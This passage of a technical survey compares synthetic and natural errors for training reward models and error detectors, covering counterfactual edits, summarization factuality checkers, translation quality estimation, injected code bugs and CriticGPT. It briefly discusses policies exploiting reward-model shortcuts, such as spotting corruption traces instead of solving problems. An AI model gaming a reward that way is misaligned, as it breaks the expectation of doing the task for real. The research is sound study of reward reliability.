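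Joshi and He give a higher threshold, 0.767, in their Proposition 1. The proof in their appendix sets the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features to zero in the test data. Under the definitions in the main text, both groups of features depend on the label, so they vary together. Leaving out this covariance changes the last term of the error from $2a/(1+a)$ to $a$ and moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.767. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, but at the 0.5 threshold, edits that cover 60% or 70% of the signal would help rather than hurt.

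The threshold also depends on what happens to the spurious features after training. If they reversed direction instead of turning into noise, the model trained without edited copies would get only half the labels right. Even edits that covered a quarter of the signal would then improve accuracy.

Suppose an error injector creates wrong solutions to 1234 × 5678 only by changing random digits. These solutions contain no dropped carries, so correct carrying appears under both the correct and incorrect labels. Training on these pairs therefore doesn't reward the detector for checking carries, where models often make mistakes.

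### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He tested the prediction on the edited SNLI pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, which they sorted by type of edit. Each training set had 1,400 examples, made up of 700 originals and 700 copies with a single type of edit. For comparison they used 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, five times on each set with different random seeds. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, on six types of edit:

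| Training data | Words replaced | Insertions | Phrases replaced | Number words | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions, about 4 points better than one trained on unedited data. It scored 67.8% on replaced words, about 7 points worse, and did 14 points worse on negations. A developer who tested this model only on insertions would conclude that the edited data had helped.

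Models trained on replaced phrases were an exception. They did fairly well on most other types, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence.

The result for insertions is more reliable than the result for replaced words, which depended on which examples were in the training set. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples, models trained on replaced words no longer did worse than the unedited baseline on other edits. Models trained on insertions still did worse, scoring 71.1% on replaced words compared with 75.1% for the baseline.

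The proportion of edited examples also matters. In another experiment, the training set had 7,000 examples, and only a tenth of them were edited copies. Models trained with insertions then scored 80.4% on replaced words, about the same as the 79.9% for unedited data. The unedited examples were apparently enough to keep the model using the other features. If this holds for reward models, training only on synthetic errors is riskier than adding some synthetic errors to many natural ones.

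A greater variety of edits also helped. Joshi and He started with insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI, whose texts differ from SNLI's, rose as the number of types grew. Adding more edited examples was less useful. Edited data did better than unedited data below about 2,000 examples, but worse beyond that. The edits seem to have repeated the same few patterns, while each new unedited example added some variety.

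*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had already compared the two kinds of data at a larger size. RoBERTa was trained on all 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues, about 1,700 of them originals, and separately on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The edited set gave no better accuracy on MultiNLI than the ordinary one. It did beat the 1,700 originals alone, so the edited copies helped, but no more than the same number of new examples would have. The edited set also contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one, which fits the explanation that it had too little variety.

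One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. On this test, RoBERTa did worse after training on the edited set than after training on either the ordinary examples or the originals alone. Joshi and He found a likely reason. Negation words signalled contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the originals, although the edits were meant to remove such artifacts. The people who made the edits had apparently used negation as a shortcut for writing contradictions, as the people who wrote SNLI had.

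Huang and colleagues concluded that paying crowd workers for edits has no obvious value for training, because an edit takes about as long to write as a new example. This argument doesn't apply to automatic injectors, whose edits cost almost nothing. But injectors also have the problem of limited variety, and it may be worse for them, since 518 people contributed edits to Kaushik's data and an injector may have only a handful of rules.

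Larger, looser edits are one way to get more variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment while keeping them similar to the originals. In some settings, adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification more than adding minimal edits made by people. But a looser edit changes more features unrelated to the label, each a possible artifact.

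### Traces of the edit in a reward model

Error injection only turns correct outputs into wrong ones, so in a reward model's synthetic training data the edited outputs are exactly the wrong ones, and any sign of editing reveals the label. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by having workers edit reviews in both directions, so an edited review was as likely to be positive as negative.

Even careful editing by people can leave traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the language-inference data it did little better than always choosing the more common class, so some edits are much harder to spot than others. If every review edit had turned a positive review negative, a classifier could have got about 77% of the sentiment labels right just by detecting the editing.

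The problem is easy to see in a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so any feature the edit left alone cancels out. If all weights start at zero, a feature that no edit changes keeps a weight of zero throughout training. If every edit makes the same change, each feature it alters gets a weight proportional to how far the edit moves that feature.

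Suppose a linear reward model is trained on edits that each change an error feature by 1 and a corruption feature by 2. The trained weights are then in the ratio 1 to 2. With weights of 1 and 2, an edited copy loses $1\times1+2\times2=5$ units of score, while a natural error with the same fault but no trace of corruption loses only 1. A threshold that catches most of the synthetic errors could easily miss the natural one. A real reward model is nonlinear and learns its own features, so the fivefold difference is only an illustration, but its training loss also favors using traces of corruption.

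At least one developer has avoided injected errors for this reason. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that takes images and text, cites three earlier studies in which preference pairs made by error injection often failed to generalise. It explains that the reward model "tends to learn the inherent patterns between edited and original responses". ByteDance instead sampled several answers to questions with known solutions and had existing models check them, so the wrong answers were natural errors. The report does not itself compare the two methods, so it is better evidence of what developers believe than of the size of the effect.

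Benchmarks for reward models can contain artifacts too. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the preferred answers to mathematics problems in RewardBench put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after an "# Answer" heading. A reward model that had learned to prefer boxes would do well on these pairs without checking the mathematics. The judge from *Self-Taught Evaluators* made its large gains on RewardBench, though nobody has shown that it used this cue.

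Some reward models also rely little on the problem when they score a solution, which is similar to guessing the label from the hypothesis. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the problem statement, and the scores of leading reward models barely changed. The scores changed considerably when they altered numbers in the solution or disrupted its reasoning. These models could therefore detect a number that doesn't fit with the lines around it, which is the kind of error that a simple injector makes, but they would be much less likely to detect a coherent solution to the wrong problem. The study does not show that synthetic training data caused this, since models trained on natural errors could also learn to score mainly for consistency.

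A broader study, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), linked several biases of reward models to artifacts in the training data. That study and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) both adapted counterfactual augmentation to reward models.

### Artifacts that a model does not use

A model may not use an artifact in its training data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) tested this on GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training policies. For each question, the dataset's makers masked a passage of a real document and asked a language model to write plausible but wrong replacements. Only the right option is therefore original text, so a policy could learn to tell original text from model-written text instead of solving the problem.

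Xin first tested how well a classifier could tell the right option from the wrong one using five surface statistics, such as the number of rare words and how much word lengths varied. Its AUROC was 0.562, barely better than guessing. For code it was 0.416. In all ten code questions that Xin inspected, the wrong option was the right one with a single small change, such as "<" to ">", which barely affects surface statistics.

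Xin then trained two copies of a small language model, one on the original questions and one on a control set in which another model had rewritten every option, which removed the difference in source. For code, the rewriting changed only the style, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the bug. Xin tested both copies on questions with rewritten options and on versions of the same questions with one wrong option restored to its original wording. If the first copy had learned to use the artifact, restoring that option should have lowered its accuracy more than the control copy's. The first copy's accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points and the control copy's by 2.7, so there was no sign that the first copy had learned to use the artifact.

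This is weak evidence that artifacts are harmless. Xin trained each policy once, for only 60 steps, and both scored below chance (25%) on the rewritten questions. Policies that had barely learned the task may not have learned the shortcut either. The test is also flawed because the wrong option that Xin put back was model-written, so a policy that had learned to prefer original human text would have had no particular reason to choose it.

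The result is also hard to apply to reward models. Xin's policies earned a reward for choosing the right letter, with no reward model involved, and the artifact was much fainter than the difference in answer length in *HaluEval*. The audit does support its method of removing the artifact from a copy of the training data and comparing models trained on the two versions.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a learned reward can benefit from synthetic errors. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. In the basic version, the reward correlated more strongly with a solution's format (0.28) than with its correctness (0.18). Adding a training signal based on agreement between final answers raised the correlation with correctness to 0.47. Adding solutions with corrupted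 numbers and symbols raised it further to 0.54, and the correlation with format fell to 0.11. The corruptions therefore added less to the correlation with correctness than the answer signal did, but they did not make the reward more dependent on format, which might have happened if the reward had mainly learned to spot the corruptions.

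## Synthetic and real errors in summaries and translations

People have marked the real errors in thousands of machine-written summaries and translations, so researchers can train a detector on synthetic errors and test it directly on real ones. The best-known comparison dates from 2021, and the summarization systems it examined were much weaker than today's. Most detectors in this field only accept or reject a text, but there are also quality-estimation models for translation, which can serve as reward models.

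### FactCC

A summary is factually consistent if the source article supports everything in it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used rules to make a training set for checking this, since no large one existed at the time, and trained a detector called FactCC on it.

They first read the output of existing systems, where the most common mistakes were wrong names, numbers and pronouns. Their program takes a sentence from a news article and changes it in several ways. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, illustrate the changes with the sentence "Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version":

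| Transformation | Change | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, by translating into another language and back | "Customers have accused Apple of misinformation…" | None |
| Name swap | "iPad" becomes "iPhone" | Now wrong |
| Number swap | "3.0" becomes "10" | Now wrong |
| Pronoun swap | "its" becomes "her" | Now wrong |
| Negation | "has been" becomes "has not been" | Now wrong |
| Noise | "has" becomes "has has" | None |

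The program adds noise to both correct and incorrect sentences, and some of its paraphrases stay correct. Signs of editing are therefore a weaker clue to the label than when every edit introduces an error.

Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on 1,003,355 of these sentences, about half of them wrong. They tested the resulting model, FactCC, on 503 sentences from real systems' summaries, which they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent sentences, was 74%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT models trained on human-written data for language inference and fact-checking scored 52%, so rule-generated errors for the right task were more useful than human-written examples from a related task.

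FactCC's $F_1$ was 0.51. Cao and colleagues counted 62 inconsistent sentences in a test set of the same size, apparently the same one. If so, FactCC caught 36 of them and wrongly flagged 43 of the 441 consistent sentences. These counts reproduce both scores. FactCC's recall was then 58% and its precision 46%.

Most of the sentences that FactCC misjudged contained commonsense mistakes. People spot these easily, but Kryściński and colleagues found them hard to express as rules, so the training data had none. FactCC also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it can't catch an error that depends on another sentence of the summary.

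### What summarization systems got wrong

Goyal and Durrett compared two datasets of news summaries to find out whether synthetic errors resemble the errors that systems make. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail reuse much of the article's wording. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest. An earlier study found faulty or unsupported content in about three quarters of XSum's reference summaries, so a system trained on them learns to add claims that the article doesn't support.

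Goyal and Durrett made synthetic errors in two ways. They applied FactCC's set of rules, and they used a model that paraphrases a reference summary and ranks its outputs. They took the tenth-ranked paraphrase, which is more likely to contain a mistake than the top one, and labelled any new information in it as wrong. They expected these mistakes to look more like a summarization system's than the rule-based errors do, because they come from a model built to write good sentences.

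They also sorted real errors by hand into four groups, according to whether the mistake concerned a named entity or quantity, an event, another noun phrase, or something else, such as garbled grammar. They divided each of the first three groups into intrinsic errors, which mix up information from the article, and extrinsic errors, which add information the article doesn't contain. In one of their examples, the article covers an Australian court case in which Paul Anastassiou represents Apple and Telstra operates the phone network. A summary that mentions "Paul Telstra" contains an intrinsic entity error, and one that adds a press conference contains an extrinsic event error.

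In 100 annotated XSum summaries by BART, then a leading system, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of summaries contained any error. In most of those errors, a system mixed up events when it shortened or merged sentences. One summary described two boys from Delaware as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

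FactCC's rules rarely produce either kind of error. Its swaps take the replacement from the article, so they rarely add anything new, and they mix up events almost only by changing a pronoun. In the sentence about the boys, every name is right and only the relation between them is wrong.

The sorting involves some judgment. The two annotators agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time when they marked the same 50 summaries. The mix of errors has also changed since 2021. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that, in summaries by the more capable models it tested, 83% of errors came from misreading the source and 17% from adding outside facts. A generator built to imitate BART's errors on XSum would now add outside facts too often, at least for those models.

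### Detection scores

Goyal and Durrett trained three detectors on each kind of synthetic error. One judges the whole summary at once. The other two judge each grammatical link between words, such as a verb and its object, and reject the summary if any link lacks support. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy over the three detectors, in percent:

| Training errors | Fresh errors of the same kind | Real summaries |
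|---|---|---|
| Rules, CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 |
| Paraphrases, CNN/Daily Mail | 91.2–97.8 | 64.4–72.1 |
| Rules, XSum | 94.3–96.1 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Paraphrases, XSum | 95.9–97.9 | 51.6–54.2 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, accuracy was about 20 points or more lower on real errors than on synthetic ones. On XSum it fell almost to chance, a drop that could not be predicted from the synthetic scores. The paraphrases, which were supposed to be more realistic, did worse than the rules on CNN/Daily Mail and about as badly on XSum.

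The CNN/Daily Mail scores may even be too high, because Goyal and Durrett saved several versions of each detector and kept the one that did best on real, human-labelled summaries. During training, accuracy on fresh synthetic errors rose steadily while accuracy on real ones fluctuated, so a developer with only synthetic errors could not have known which version to keep.

Human labels helped a great deal on XSum. The best detector reached 78.7% after training on 2,000 summaries with human labels for individual words, compared with at least 40,000 examples in the synthetic training data. The two detectors that trained only on a verdict for each summary scored 65.6% and 70.9%. A lack of word-level labels can't explain why the synthetic data failed, because a rule that creates an error records exactly which words it changed.

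But on CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on XSum's human labels scored only 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for training on rule-made errors. The XSum errors were natural, but they came from systems that invent facts, while the CNN/Daily Mail systems mostly mix facts up. Natural errors from a different setting can therefore be worse training data than synthetic errors from the setting being tested.

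The labels did transfer between systems trained on the same dataset. For each of four XSum systems, Goyal and Durrett compared detectors trained with and without labelled summaries from that system. Leaving those summaries out changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. All four systems had learned from the same faulty references, which probably gave them similar errors. A policy that grows much stronger during training may not make errors so similar to those of its earlier versions.

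An imperfect detector can still be useful. Goyal and Durrett used their best detector to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then trained a new summarization system, ignoring those words during training. People rated the summaries of 50 articles, and the average share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37% to 47%. They used the detector only to clean the training data, so the new system had no opportunity to learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

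### Quality estimation for translation

Quality estimation means judging a translation from the source sentence alone, without a correct translation to compare it with. In the usual scheme, professional annotators mark each error and grade it as minor, major or critical. Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, turn these marks into a score for a translation of $n$ words:

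$$s = 1-\frac{n_{\text{minor}}+5\,n_{\text{major}}+10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{n}.$$

A ten-word translation with one minor and one major error scores 0.4, and a single critical error brings it down to 0. A model that predicts this score can rank translations or reward the system that writes them.

Developers also use synthetic errors for summaries and translations, and their realism is again in doubt. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of translation from Sinhala to English, describes a 2021 method that damages good sentences and has a language model reconstruct them into fluent but wrong ones. It also cites a later objection that the worst real failures are of a different kind, with some repeating the same words over and over and others having little or nothing to do with the source.

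Geng and colleagues found problems with two earlier methods of making training data for quality estimation. MQMQE removes random spans from a correct translation and fills them with poor choices from a translation model. The results are not fluent, and the cuts often break up phrases that an annotator would mark as a whole. The same model then rates the severity of the errors, although it tends to be overconfident in its own output. InstructScore uses GPT-4 to write errors of a given severity. These errors are fluent and accurately labeled, but they are unlike those a good translation model makes.

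The ADSQE method has a translation model, called the Generator, translate the source sentence. At each point, the Generator keeps the human reference's wording if it assigns that wording a high enough probability, and otherwise uses its own. The synthetic translation therefore departs from the reference only where the Generator would naturally have written something else. In one example, a man decides to act "without anyone's consent" in the reference but "with his consent" in the synthetic translation.

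Words that match the reference count as correct. The others may be errors or harmless alternatives, so a second translation model, the Annotator, estimates how likely each one is. A likely word counts as correct, and the less likely a word is, the more severe its label. The Annotator's estimates are better informed because it has already trained on this sentence and its reference. Finally, a program extends each group of wrong words to the shortest complete phrase that contains it, because human annotators usually mark phrases. The finished quality-estimation model never receives a reference.

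Geng and colleagues trained models on each kind of synthetic data alone and measured how well they ranked real translations. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100:

| Synthetic data | English–German | Chinese–English | Hebrew–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQMQE | 24.1 | 6.5 | 25.9 |
| InstructScore | 12.1 | 30.5 | 31.7 |
| ADSQE | 35.8 | 37.5 | 56.5 |

InstructScore was trained on 10,000 examples, and each of the others on 500,000. When trained on 10,000 examples of its own, ADSQE was still better than InstructScore at ranking English–German translations but slightly worse at marking which words were wrong.

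Further training on human-labelled translations raised ADSQE's score to 43.2 for English–German and 46.4 for Chinese–English. CometKiwi, a leading model several times larger, scored 40.5 and 40.4. The human labels added 7 to 9 points even after training on the better synthetic data, so ADSQE had only partly closed the gap between synthetic and human-labelled data.

Much of the improvement came from better labels. On English–German, the correlation fell from 35.8 to 31.0 without the extension to whole phrases, and to 11.2 without the Annotator as well. The Annotator also had to be a different model from the Generator. When one model did both jobs, it labelled at most 1.6% of its output as wrong, compared with 19.2% for a separate Annotator, and the correlation fell to between 25.9 and 29.0.

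Geng and colleagues trained three Generators on 1, 5 and 20 million sentence pairs. Training data from the 5-million-pair Generator gave the best results. The strongest Generator, trained on 20 million pairs, produced the most realistic translations, but fewer than 1% of its words differed from the reference, which left almost no errors to learn from. The one trained on 1 million pairs made plenty of errors, but its translations were less like real ones.

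Geng and colleagues measured these correlations on fixed sets of translations. They did not train a translation system to raise the scores, so their results do not show how well the model would work as a reward.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors of hallucinations (statements that are false or that the source doesn't support) use better models and more varied synthetic errors, but many still do worse on real errors. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had language models introduce errors into correct claims about a document using nine strategies, such as merging two sentences or turning a forecast into a fact. Their checkers, which name the type of error, scored 91% and 92% on a hand-verified test made with the same strategies, but about 77% on FRANK, a set of real summaries in which people marked the errors.

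The true drop is probably larger, because on FRANK a checker only had to decide whether there was an error, not name its type. The better checker beat GPT-5, which had no special training for this, by 43 points on the synthetic test (92% to 49%) but by less than one point on FRANK. Some of the 43-point lead may come from having learned the synthetic test's categories. The training did help with real errors, though, since Qwen3-8B without it scored 65% on FRANK.

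Natural errors can also be harder to find. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested this on long image captions, using general models that were prompted but not trained for the task. Gemini 3 Pro's $F_1$ for marking wrong words was 0.64 on injected errors and 0.10 on real ones. Training on synthetic errors can't explain this gap, so some of the drop in trained detectors may also come from difficulty. The models' ranking was almost the same on both kinds of error, so a synthetic test may be good enough for choosing between detectors, even if it badly overstates what they will catch. The ranking is less reliable if one of the detectors was trained on errors from the same injector.

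Synthetic training data may leave out some types of error altogether. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) checked a language model's summaries of 80 software bug reports. About 48% of the content they labelled was incomplete and 12% was fabricated. They trained a detector on summaries with injected inconsistencies, and it reached an $F_1$ of 0.89 on test summaries with the same kind of errors. That score is weak evidence of how often the detector would notice missing content, the most common fault in the real summaries.

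Synthetic claims can also be too simple. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, counted how many linked facts a reader has to connect to verify a claim. One fact was enough for 71% of the correct claims in the training data of MiniCheck, a leading detector, but for only 43% to 51% of correct claims that language models had written in ordinary use. Lei and colleagues therefore generated claims that depend on three or four linked facts. To make a claim unsupported, they deleted one of the links from the document and left the claim unchanged. Each claim then appears with both labels, so a detector can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. Their small detector did better than GPT-4o on a benchmark of real model errors, but they had used labelled examples to choose its threshold separately for each dataset.

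Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared detectors trained on synthetic and natural errors using the same human-annotated texts. The table gives their average $F_1$ for marking the wrong words in three sets of summaries:

| Detector | Training data | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Older systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth detector | Natural errors from RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| LettuceDetect | Natural errors from RAGTruth | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
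| FAVA | Synthetic errors | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | None, only a prompt | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The detectors trained on natural errors did well on RAGTruth, the dataset they were trained on, and much worse elsewhere. Goyal and Durrett's detectors had shown the same pattern in 2021. FAVA came close to the RAGTruth-trained detectors on RAGTruth without having trained on it. That result is less impressive than it looks, because errors make up only 3% of the words in these summaries, and a detector gets full marks for flagging nothing in a clean summary. FAVA did worst where nearly all summaries contained errors. Some of the human labels are also unreliable. Huang and Lane had a language model review the marked errors that GPT-5-mini had missed completely, and the reviewing model attributed 64% of them to annotation mistakes.

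The rate of errors in the training data matters as well as their kind. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) uses "semi-natural" for errors that a model makes by itself under conditions that encourage them. In PsiloQA, for example, models answer questions without the text they need. The answers are real attempts, but 96% of those in the training set contain a hallucination. Huang and Lane found that a detector trained on them flags far too much. Its $F_1$ was 0.55 on the summaries by older systems but 0.05 on RAGTruth's summaries.

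Transfer to real errors is sometimes good. The *HalluPeer* detector caught all 20 false claims in real peer reviews, though with so few claims, a detector with a true recall of 86% would catch them all about one time in twenty. It also wrongly flagged 22% of clean real reviews. In a synthetic test, a detector built on the same language model but trained on another conference's reviews wrongly flagged only about 4% of clean reviews, judging by its published scores. Some of the false alarms on real reviews arose because reviewers quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector treated the exaggeration as the reviewer's own.

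## Injected and real bugs in code

Researchers can often prove that code is wrong by running tests, so natural errors with known labels are easier to collect for code than for summaries. Two projects that trained detectors on injected bugs had very different results on real ones. A bug detector from 2022 was close to perfect on injected bugs and nearly useless on real bugs. In 2024 OpenAI trained a critic mostly on bugs that people had planted, and reviewers preferred its comments on a model's real mistakes to human comments.

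### A detector for variable misuse

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, by Jingxuan He, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, deals with small bugs in Python programs. The main example is variable misuse, where a programmer writes one variable's name in place of another's. For instance, a function in the image library imgaug uses four comparisons to check two distances, `x_px` and `y_px`. The last comparison uses `x_px` where it needs `y_px`.

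The team fine-tuned CuBERT, a language model pretrained on source code, to classify functions as buggy or correct. Half of the training functions were correct. The other half were copies in which a program had replaced one variable with another, chosen at random. The team then tested the classifier on three sets of functions:

| Test set | Buggy functions | Correct functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
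| I | 336 with an injected bug | 336 | Close to perfect |
| II | 336 with a real bug | The same 336 | Precision 7 points lower, recall 56 points lower |
| III | The same 336 real bugs | 61,539 | Precision of 3% |

Only the bugs change between sets I and II. The team found the real ones by searching GitHub histories for fixes that matched the injector's own rules, so the injector could have produced any of them. Missing types of error therefore can't explain this gap, though they explain part of the gap for summaries. The gap must come from which variables get confused and where. In the imgaug function, a random replacement could just as well have put `self` into the comparison, and comparing an object with a number looks odd at once. Programmers probably tend to confuse variables that have similar names and hold similar values.

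Precision fell so little because sets I and II contain the same correct functions, so the classifier raises the same false alarms on both. The paper gives full figures for a closely related classifier, which caught 35% of the real bugs and had a precision of 3.4% on set III. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.4% of correct functions. At that rate, a fall in recall from 91% to 35% lowers precision on a balanced set from 94% to 87%, close to the drop the team measured.

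### Why rare bugs ruin precision

The fall to 3% comes from the rarity of bugs, which lowers precision as it did for summaries. Suppose that a share $b$ of programs is buggy, and that a detector has recall $R$ and flags a share $F$ of correct programs. Its precision is then

$$P=\frac{Rb}{Rb+F(1-b)}.$$

A bug detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has 95% precision when half the programs are buggy. The ETH Zurich team cites an estimate that real code has about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. Among those 2,001 programs, the detector would raise 100 false alarms and catch 0.9 bugs on average, so its precision would be under 1%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it could raise only one false alarm for every 2,200 or so correct programs.

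The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% and varies both the recall and the share of buggy programs:

| Buggy programs | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 35% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% | 43.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 6.6% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Test set III has 183 correct functions for each bug. Even if recall had stayed at 91%, a false-alarm rate of 5.4% would have brought precision down to about 8%. Precision therefore fell mostly because bugs are rare in this set, whereas the drop in recall was almost entirely due to the difference between real and injected bugs.

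For a tool that scans finished software, the rarity of bugs is a more serious problem than the loss of recall, because programmers soon ignore a tool whose warnings are nearly all wrong. For a reward model, the loss of recall usually matters more, since a policy in training may get a large share of its tasks wrong. A reward model with a recall of 35% would accept about two thirds of the policy's wrong programs.

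### Adding a few hundred real bugs

To fix both problems, the team trained the classifier in two phases. The first phase used about 150,000 correct functions and the same number of copies with injected bugs. The second used real bugs mixed with a realistic amount of correct code. For variable misuse, the second phase had 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions. The team also trained classifiers for wrong operators, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and for function arguments in the wrong order. The real bugs used for testing came from different software projects than those used for training.

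The table gives precision and recall, in percent, on test sets of real bugs with a realistic amount of correct code:

| Training | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only, balanced | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 | 1.3 / 39.8 |
| Real bugs only | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Both kinds in one phase | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 32.9 |
| Two phases, injected bugs in both | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 | 44.2 / 7.7 |
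| Two phases, real bugs in the second | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 | 73.7 / 5.7 |

The fourth row separates the two causes by using the realistic amount of correct code in the second phase but keeping the bugs injected. For variable misuse, the change in the amount of correct code alone raised precision from 3% to 36%, because the classifier flagged code far less often, and recall fell to 6%. Using real bugs in the second phase then raised both precision and recall. The injected bugs were still necessary, because the variable misuse classifier flagged nothing when trained on real bugs alone.

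A stricter threshold could also raise precision while lowering recall. The team checked for this with average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. For variable misuse and wrong operators, two-phase training gave three to four times the average precision of training on injected bugs alone or on injected and real bugs together. For swapped arguments, two-phase training had no clear advantage, so the higher precision there may reflect little more than a stricter threshold.

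As the team added real bugs in the second phase, recall fell at first and began to recover only once they had included roughly 16% to 32% of the real training data.

The team then ran the classifiers on the latest versions of projects they had not used in training. They inspected 100 warnings about variable misuse and found 50 bugs, 10 lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 false alarms. This is fairly close to the precision on the test set. For swapped arguments, 80 of 100 warnings were false alarms, compared with 26% on the test set. Many of these false alarms involved project-specific functions that were not in the training data.

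The resulting bug finder is useful, but it would make a poor reward model because it misses 86% of real variable misuses. A policy that made such mistakes would seldom lose reward for them. The real bugs also came from human programmers, and a model may confuse variables in different places than people do.

### OpenAI's critic

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. Given a question and an answer, it quotes parts of the answer and comments on their problems, but does not classify the answer as right or wrong.

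To make the training data, contractors added subtle bugs to Python answers by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder to find.

The contractor then ranked several critiques of the damaged answer, including one made from their own explanation. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that scored highly. Most training answers contained planted bugs, but some were unaltered. In most evaluations, a search procedure produced 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the best combination of reward score and number of comments.

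Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On ChatGPT's natural errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons, both against human reviewers' critiques and against ChatGPT's. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

The difference between 80% and 63% is an imperfect measure of transfer. Contractors had already identified each of the natural errors as a clear problem in an answer they rated poorly. McAleese and colleagues found that these errors were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to spot, so CriticGPT faced stronger human competition on them. The percentages also measure preference rather than detection, because contractors took accuracy, brevity and style into account.

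Other results show that transfer was incomplete. Before the team added the search procedure, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. CriticGPT had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Joshi and He predicted a similar effect from training on incomplete edits, where a model stops using signals that the edits never change.

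CriticGPT's critiques contained more imaginary problems and trivial complaints than human critiques, though fewer than ChatGPT's. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, they removed some of these, and the edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone.

To look for errors that people had missed, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, and this exposed hundreds of errors. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

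The comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it should. The 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. A convincing critique may also have swayed some contractors. Even so, the critic found many errors outside the domain of the planted bugs it was trained on.

An experiment with competition programming went less well. The team sampled many solutions to hard problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The errors were natural, and nobody had selected them for being easy to notice. However, this critic was weaker than the final version and had far less computing power than the team had used to find the solutions.

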